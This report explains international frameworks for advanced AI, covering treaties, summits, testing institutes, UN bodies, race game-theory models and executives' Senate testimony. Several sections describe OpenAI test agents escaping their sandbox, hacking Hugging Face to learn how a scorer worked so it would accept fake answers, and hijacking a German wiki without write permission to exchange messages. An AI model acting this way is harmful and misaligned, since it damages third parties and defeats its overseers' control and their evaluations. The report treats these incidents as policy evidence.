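# International Rules for Advanced AI and the Part AI Developers Play in Shaping Them

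## What counts as an international AI framework, and what exists already?

International AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and international organisations to agree on cross-border rules for artificial intelligence. It became a regular subject of diplomacy in 2023, when the G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process and the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Since then, chief executives of AI companies have signed declarations beside heads of government and asked legislatures for regulation. Diplomats and executives call most of the resulting arrangements "frameworks", a word that can mean a binding treaty or a voluntary statement.

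### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary in 2026. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or China's DeepSeek.

Many developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Others, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This matters to regulators because a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards. Nine governments and nine companies acknowledged that risk in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, while defending open-weight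 release as useful for research.

A binding rule has legal force and a penalty. Under the European Union's AI Act, the best-known example, developers of general-purpose models must document technical details for regulators, and firms that fail to comply face fines that scale with their worldwide turnover, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. A voluntary commitment is a public promise without a penalty, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

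Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Testers could use DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem is meant to measure how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale's research lead was most surprised that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely.

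A standards body writes tests and requirements and certifies that developers meet them. California is building something close to this. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ experts to audit AI systems. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a legislator behind the law raised an obvious weakness in this arrangement, which is that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge.

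### Four things the word "framework" covers

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law only on the states that ratify it, meaning that they complete their domestic approval and formally accept its obligations. Portfolio's Hungarian analysis *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that a state that has only signed has a narrower duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Companies do not join treaties, so a treaty normally reaches a developer only after a government has turned it into national law. The strength of the national regulator therefore matters as much as the treaty's wording.

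Common technical standards are shared answers to questions such as which tests to run on a model and what result should count as dangerous. They are not binding by themselves, but they start to matter when a law, an insurer or a government purchasing office requires them, because a developer that ignores them then breaks the law or loses business.

A body that inspects or certifies can act directly on a developer by asking for documents, sending people in and refusing approval. These powers come entirely from the law or treaty that created it, and without one it can act only by invitation. The usual comparison from outside AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with states.

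A forum brings governments together to talk and perhaps to issue a joint statement. It cannot make anyone adopt anything, though its declarations are easy to mistake for rules. Forums are still useful because governments rarely negotiate a treaty on a subject they have never discussed.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty among international AI frameworks is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. Only the EU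 had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification at a ministerial session in Moldova.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of a little over three months (Council of Europe, 2024). It has one so far, from the EU, which does not count as a member state. Four more in December 2026 would bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027. At least three of those four would have to come from member states such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom, so only one could come from a non-member such as the United States, Canada or Japan.

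The convention also places fewer demands on developers than the phrase "binding treaty" suggests. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, including most of what frontier developers do, a party must only "address risks and impacts", and it can choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU cited its AI Act. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

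A further exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exempts most of a frontier model's development before release. The definition of an AI system also doesn't single out frontier models, so the same general principles apply to a spam filter and a model that can attack computer networks, though parties should scale their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

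Enforcement is mostly left to each party, which sets up its own oversight mechanism and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can interpret the text, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine a government or a company.

Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute concluded, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), that exempting most private-sector activity would probably limit the treaty's effect. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting rights-based regulation without changing much at home. According to Portfolio, ratification is slow because domestic approval takes time, and perhaps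 also because governments hesitate to start a Conference that could gradually limit their choices while competitors accept no similar duties. The EU was able to move first because it already had a detailed law.

### The G7 Hiroshima process

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 issued a code of conduct addressed directly to organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, and the G7 later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find ways of monitoring how companies apply it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD's mandate describes companies' application of the code as voluntary.

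On 7 February 2025 the OECD opened its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which organisations in the AI business answer structured questions about how they manage risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Only 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 2 June 2026 and invited companies to update their reports every year. The reports make companies easier to compare, but a company that files nothing faces no penalty.

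### The summits

The AI summits are the forum the public knows best. They began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. New Delhi hosted the fourth in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The hosts have also changed the theme, from safety at Bletchley to "impact" in New Delhi, where economic growth and shared benefits were near the top of the agenda.

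The New Delhi Declaration has the widest support of any text in this field. At first, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government-backed reference page, gives a total of 91. Broad support was easier to win because the declaration contains no concrete commitments and the initiatives attached to it are voluntary. The Seoul summit produced company safety commitments that were more specific to frontier models, but these were also voluntary.

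Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Geneva will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister in charge, Albert Rösti, wants a joint declaration from Geneva that the next host can develop further. Rösti also wants companies to set most of the rules for trustworthy AI themselves. Switzerland signed the Council of Europe convention in March 2025, but signing settled little about its domestic rules.

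### The network of national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a network of these institutes. The network comes closer than any other existing arrangement to producing common technical standards.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, to compare evaluation methods (UK AI Security Institute,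 2026). That month NAAIMES (2026) published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, the outside experts who test a developer's models. Its stated purpose leans towards adoption, on the reasoning that businesses and governments need good measurements before they can decide how to use AI.

The network has no authority over developers, and its members do not all have the same goals for it. The US standards agency NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, wrote in February that the institute would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. China is not a member, so methods that the ten members agree on may have little influence on Chinese developers.

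### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Two newer bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are open to the whole world. Both originated in the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025 (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026). According to Fudan University (2026), the panel gathers the evidence and the dialogue gives 193 member states, companies and researchers a place to discuss it.

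The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government or company, according to the United Nations. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it at the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres drew three points from the report: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over AI, and the persuasiveness of AI-enabled falsehoods. The United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next Dialogue for May 2027 in New York.

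It is unclear whether governments will listen to the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel has at least shown that it can move quickly. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Guterres then encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage with the panel's work, but neither he nor the panel can order a company to open its records.

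### Where the instruments stand in late 2026

| Instrument | Who is in | Binding? | Covers frontier models? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories, including the US, UK, Japan and EU; only the EU has ratified | Yes, once in force; not yet in force | Only as AI systems in general; mostly exempts unreleased systems | Each party's own oversight body; the Conference of the Parties can only recommend |
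| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) and reporting framework (2025) | G7 governments; 25 organisations had reported by May 2026 | No | Yes, as "advanced AI systems" | Nobody; the OECD collects and reviews reports |
| AI summits (since 2023) | 86 countries and two organisations at first in New Delhi, including the US and China | No | In part, mainly through the Seoul company commitments | Nobody |
| NAAIMES, the network of institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU; not China | No | Yes, as its main subject | Nobody; members publish guidance |
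| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts in a personal capacity | No | Yes, as a subject of study | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all 193 member states | No | Yes, as a topic of discussion | Nobody |

The Council of Europe convention, the one instrument designed to bind states, is not yet in force and contains no duty specific to frontier models. The instruments that cover frontier models in detail are not binding. The only arrangements that include both the United States and China are the summits and the UN Dialogue, which are forums. No international body exists to inspect or certify advanced AI. The Hugging Face hack fell mostly outside these arrangements. It happened during a developer's own test, a stage that the convention largely does not cover for unreleased systems, and no international body had both a mandate to investigate it and the power to demand evidence.

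Several groups asked for such a body within weeks. Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. In October, according to Report, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body to oversee containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. The governments and companies that met in Paris on 9 November did not go as far. In their declaration, published by Government.nl, they committed in general terms to sharing information and reporting incidents. They recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but did not promise to do either.

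## Why should rules for advanced AI be agreed between countries?

The scientists and diplomats who asked for an international body after the Hugging Face hack drew on four older arguments: harm from AI crosses borders; anyone who is careful alone falls behind competitors; developers can move to the country with the weakest rules; and incompatible national rules cost companies more, and protect the public less, than shared rules would. These arguments are independent of each other, and the hack supports some of them much better than others.

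### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI had tried to seal the test off from the internet, and had left out safeguards that it applies to public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents, programs in which a model works on a task by itself for long periods, found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release drove most of what followed.

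The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the records at OpenAI's request. They found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the improvised message board took part. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) states that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept fake answers. They weren't after the real test answers, because they had already worked out how to fake them. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

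Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. An alarm at OpenAI went off only on 19 July, and the company took responsibility two days later. In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

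### Harm that crosses borders

One argument for international rules is that an AI system built in one country can do serious harm in another, and that the harmed country cannot prevent this with its own laws. If both claims are true, that country's safety depends on rules in the developer's country, which it can influence only by agreement.

The Hugging Face hack is a poor example of harm abroad because Hugging Face is a New York company, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* notes, and OpenAI is in San Francisco. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record, and American law could in principle cover the whole incident.

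In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it to pass messages to each other. They had permission to read the site but not to write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Still, the case shows that agents can interfere with property abroad without anyone directing them to.

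The evidence that advanced AI could cause serious damage is expert judgement. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives from more than two dozen countries signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

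The statement calls reducing the risk a global priority, but it gives no probability and proposes no rules. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind it, went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that reducing the risk "will require global action" and comparing the task with cooperation on nuclear weapons. The list of signatories is good evidence that the people building the technology take the risk of extinction seriously, but it is little help in judging how likely extinction is.

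Countries also have more power than the argument implies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and order corrective measures. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). OpenAI, an American company, filed a report with the Commission about the wiki.

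This protection has a gap, however, because the duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack never was, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the same applies to the agents on the wiki. A European regulator therefore has little power over a test of an unreleased model in California, even if the agents end up on a European website. This makes the argument about borders strong for unreleased models.

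### Caution in a race

The competition argument holds only if caution causes delays or costs money, a rival gains from the delay, and the rival is unwilling to slow down unless something makes it. OpenAI's conduct after the hack bears on all three conditions. It paused one kind of training on its newest models, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

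Although caution was expensive and rivals were close, a public embarrassment was enough to make OpenAI slow down by itself, at least for a time. There is also evidence of pressure to move faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 over concerns that release schedules were taking priority over safety.

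A simple game shows when competition defeats caution. Two players, which can be companies or countries, each choose to restrain themselves or to race. Each racer imposes an expected harm *c* on both players. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2 − 2*c*. If only one races, it gets 4 − *c*, while the other, left behind and still exposed to the harm, gets −*c*. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *c*.

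If the other player holds back, racing gives 4 − *c* and holding back gives 3, so racing is the better choice when *c* is below 1. If the other player races, racing gives 2 − 2*c* and holding back gives −*c*, so racing is the better choice when *c* is below 2.

| Harm per racer (*c*) | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Both race |
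| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Both restrain, or both race |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Both restrain |

When *c* is 0.5, racing is better whatever the other player does, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by restraining themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise does not solve it because each player gains by breaking it. With a fine above 0.5, a player loses by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. With a fine above 1.5, a player does better to restrain itself even if its rival races. Binding rules therefore have the greatest advantage over declarations like New Delhi's when the harm is real but moderate.

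When *c* is 1.5, two outcomes are stable. A player that expects the other to restrain itself does better by doing the same (3 against 2.5), and a player that expects the other to race does better by racing too (−1 against −1.5). Which outcome happens depends on how likely each player thinks the other is to restrain itself. Restraint is the better choice only if that probability is greater than 2 − *c*, which is 50% here and would be 90% if *c* were 1.1. Governments in this position mainly need assurance, meaning a way to see that the other side has really slowed down.

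When *c* is 3, restraint is better in every case, so no agreement is necessary as long as both players understand the danger. But if one government believes that *c* is 3 while its rival believes it is 0.5, the first restrains itself and the rival races. Shared evidence about the risk is therefore useful even when *c* is 3.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model of two states, one of them possibly ahead, in which a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found situations that match all three cases, and one that cannot arise in a game between equals. In that situation, the leading state is likely to win and fears catastrophe, so it pauses, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races. They concede that the room for a pause looks limited at present, but think it is growing because experts, governments and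 the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Public worry, however, is only an indirect guide to how leaders would act. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe. Both sides suffer the catastrophe in that model, so it cancels out when each player compares its options. The small game gives a similar result if two racers do no more harm than one. A player that expects the other to race then gets 2 − *c* by racing and −*c* by staying out, so it races whatever the value of *c*. The disagreement depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It plausibly does, since a close race leaves both sides less time for testing. But if one uncontrolled system could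 do the worst possible damage, a government would gain little safety by staying out.

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how much safety each team gives up to win. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

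If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. If every team knows every other team's ability, the risk for two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has the most reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates agreements that depend on openness about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues add that trust and joint projects reduce enmity, and that friendlier teams could agree to leave the race.

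Companies and countries can be in the same game, but the remedy differs. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a race between companies that want the income from automating human work and a race between governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A national law can penalise every company in the country, but not another state, and the fear of losing a lead to China makes some American officials and executives wary of slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that the prize is as clear as a payoff of 4 suggests, and asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

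### Would developers move?

The argument about lax jurisdictions requires that countries' rules differ, that a rule binds a developer only where it is based, and that moving costs less than complying. Rules certainly differ, but the other two premises are weak.

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office will monitor American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. A developer that moved to a permissive country would gain little unless it also gave up its European customers. It would still need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Aguirre argues that governments could use this bottleneck to enforce limits on computing power.

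The argument for international rules is stronger for open-weight models, which can move to any country even if the company stays. Enforcement is another weak point. The European unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web, though the EU was hiring 38 more for the AI Office. Governments might also soften their rules for fear of losing developers, even if no developer would leave. This is harder to observe than relocation, and harder to rule out.

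### The price of incompatible rules

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that policies on biological, cyber and autonomy risks would work better, and burden companies less, if countries coordinated them. Companies could then meet compatible standards, and regulators could learn from each other how to measure and reduce the risks. He has an interest in lighter compliance, and rules that suit the largest developers can also shut out smaller ones.

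Uncoordinated rules can be very disruptive. In 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop foreigners, including its own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. A few hours later Anthropic switched both off for every customer, including Americans, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. This is good evidence of the disruption, but not that uncoordinated rules protect people less, since the models were also unavailable for a while to anyone who might have misused them.

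Different national rules weaken protection if a danger slips between them, and the responses to the Hugging Face hack hint at how this could happen. According to Tech Policy Press, European regulators saw the hack as an example of the systemic risks that the AI Act already covers, while US lawmakers proposed that developers be able to shut down dangerous models. Incidents can also fall outside reporting rules. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm, but it has no obvious deadline for an incident like the wiki takeover, which caused no demonstrated damage. A common definition of an incident would help. But different rules can also overlap, so that one regulator catches what another misses, while a gap in a single global rule would exist everywhere.

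### Is it too early?

Amodei cites two versions of an old objection to regulating new technology, that the rules will miss the real risks. One, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. He uses both to explain why Anthropic at first asked mainly for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. A stricter law in 2023 or 2024 might have produced pointless paperwork. In his experience with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, minor requirements can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort while the policy omits some of the biggest risks.

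The objection has more force against a treaty than against a national law, because many governments have to agree to change a treaty. But the Collingridge dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because a technology gets harder to control with time. While Amodei was still recommending transparency first, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called that approach dangerously naive given his own timeline, which put very powerful AI only a year or two away. By June 2026 Amodei had decided that the risks were clear enough for binding rules, though he still advised against preparing too precisely for dangers that had not yet appeared.

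Treaties are also slow. The Council of Europe convention is still not in force after two years, so governments that wait for certainty before negotiating will face a further delay while they negotiate and ratify. A sensible compromise would be a treaty that sets out who must test models and report incidents, and leaves the content of the tests to people who can revise it every few months.

### Who would hold the power?

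A body that can approve or block the most capable models would be very powerful, and a government or company might capture it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "empower bureaucracies" as well as help China. In the statement OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI.

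One reply is that power is already concentrating without any global body. Aguirre expects the AI race itself to give a few giant companies control over large parts of the economy. Amodei doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. He proposes international coordination without a central authority, in which a coalition of democracies would adopt compatible rules. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join later. This avoids a world regulator but creates a different imbalance, because members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries outside the coalition could fairly complain that it was writing global rules without them.

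### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a premise of much of the talk about an AI race. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI is transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and is not a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on gains in capability. They want institutional reform and a broad set of defences, with much more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected. On this view, governments have more time than the race models imply, and much of the work is domestic.

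This would also change the game, because the payoff for racing alone falls if being first brings less. If that payoff dropped from 4 − *c* to 3 − *c*, mutual restraint would be stable for any *c* above zero. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a pause. The value of *c* is also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, listed in *The newsletter at a glance*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, governments would have to guess which row of the table they are in.

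The Hugging Face hack supports both sides in part. The agents caused trouble from inside a test, before release, so the slow pace at which institutions adopt AI offered no protection. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion largely with its own AI, days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Resilience worked in this case, though against agents that were pursuing a test score rather than trying to cause damage.

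### Could national rules be enough?

Frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China, so a strong American law would cover most of those outside China. Laws like the EU's, which apply to companies that sell in its market, reach further still. Companies also volunteer information across borders without a treaty. According to officials quoted in The Financial Express, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, both briefed the European Commission before their incidents became public.

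Aguirre, who wants much stricter limits than most governments do, would also start with national measures, beginning with immediate oversight and legal liability, and build towards international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons. National rules could end a race between companies in one country and cover most products on sale. But they would not solve the problem of tests of unreleased models that affect other countries, or of governments that keep racing because each expects the other to continue. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when two states are almost equally advanced. A national law that slowed only one of them would leave the other free to pull ahead.

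## What have AI company leaders told lawmakers?

Company leaders have given governments their views on AI rules in person, mostly before US congressional committees and occasionally at the UN Security Council. Their requests have changed a good deal since 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, then told another Senate committee two years later that government approval before release would be "disastrous". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for mandatory tests in 2023 and for a coordinated slowdown in 2026.

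### How a hearing works

When a congressional committee holds a hearing to gather evidence, its chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the subject and invites most of the witnesses, and so has a lot of influence over what the public hears. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called his May 2023 hearing "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and seated Altman beside one of the industry's best-known critics. Ted Cruz, a Republican, chaired the May 2025 hearing, where all four witnesses were technology executives. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) described it as a study of how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation.

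Each witness files a written statement and gives a shorter version aloud. Members then take turns asking questions, and in May 2023 each had seven minutes. Members can send more questions afterwards, and the written answers go into the published record. Altman answered written questions from four senators.

Many committees also put witnesses under oath, and lying to Congress is a crime, so testimony is fairly reliable on facts, such as whether a company ran a particular test. But an executive who asks for a law can still lobby against it the following year. A promise made in testimony has no legal force of its own, though senators can quote it back. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester did something similar in 2025, when she asked Altman whether OpenAI was honouring its founding charter, according to the Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman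 During Commerce Hearing* (2025).

Executives tend to avoid making promises to lawmakers. In 2023 Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to commit to training on musicians' copyrighted work only with their consent. He replied that the OpenAI music system she had in mind was a research release, not a product. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising, Altman said he preferred subscriptions but "wouldn't say never".

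### Altman's request for a licence

Altman first testified on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. In his opening remarks, before any senator had asked about licensing, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could take a licence away. He also wanted safety standards that included tests a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

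Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, but he preferred a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his proposal, smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licence, as the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can.

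Altman was less definite about international rules than his reputation suggests. When Senator Richard Durbin pointed out that an American agency could do nothing about AI from abroad, Altman answered that the United States should lead but that something global was necessary, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought this was workable because few companies could make competitive chips and the United States had power over them. But when Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman said a world organisation wasn't strictly necessary, as long as some controls had global effect.

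### Who disagreed in 2023

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who has founded AI companies, testified alongside Altman as a critic. He told senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and argued against trusting them by pointing to OpenAI. It had promised at its founding to work without any need for a financial return, and seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft. When Altman was asked about his worst nightmare and talked about jobs, Marcus told the chair that this wasn't Altman's worst fear. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

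Marcus wanted stronger government oversight than Altman. He proposed a cabinet-level agency and a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, in which developers must show that the benefits outweigh the harms. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. He also suggested a neutral international organisation for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and argued that companies would benefit from global rules by not having to train a different model for each country. Both men agreed that government should license powerful models, and differed mainly over how far to rely on developers' own judgement.

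IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed the agency. She wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and said a new agency could delay action on present harms. Graham found it hard to believe that a technology she herself called transformative needed no new agency. Hirono objected that models are difficult to sort by use, because the same tool can be used to write a joke or commit election fraud. That is a serious problem for general-purpose models, although IBM's approach suits a company that mostly sells AI to other businesses for defined tasks.

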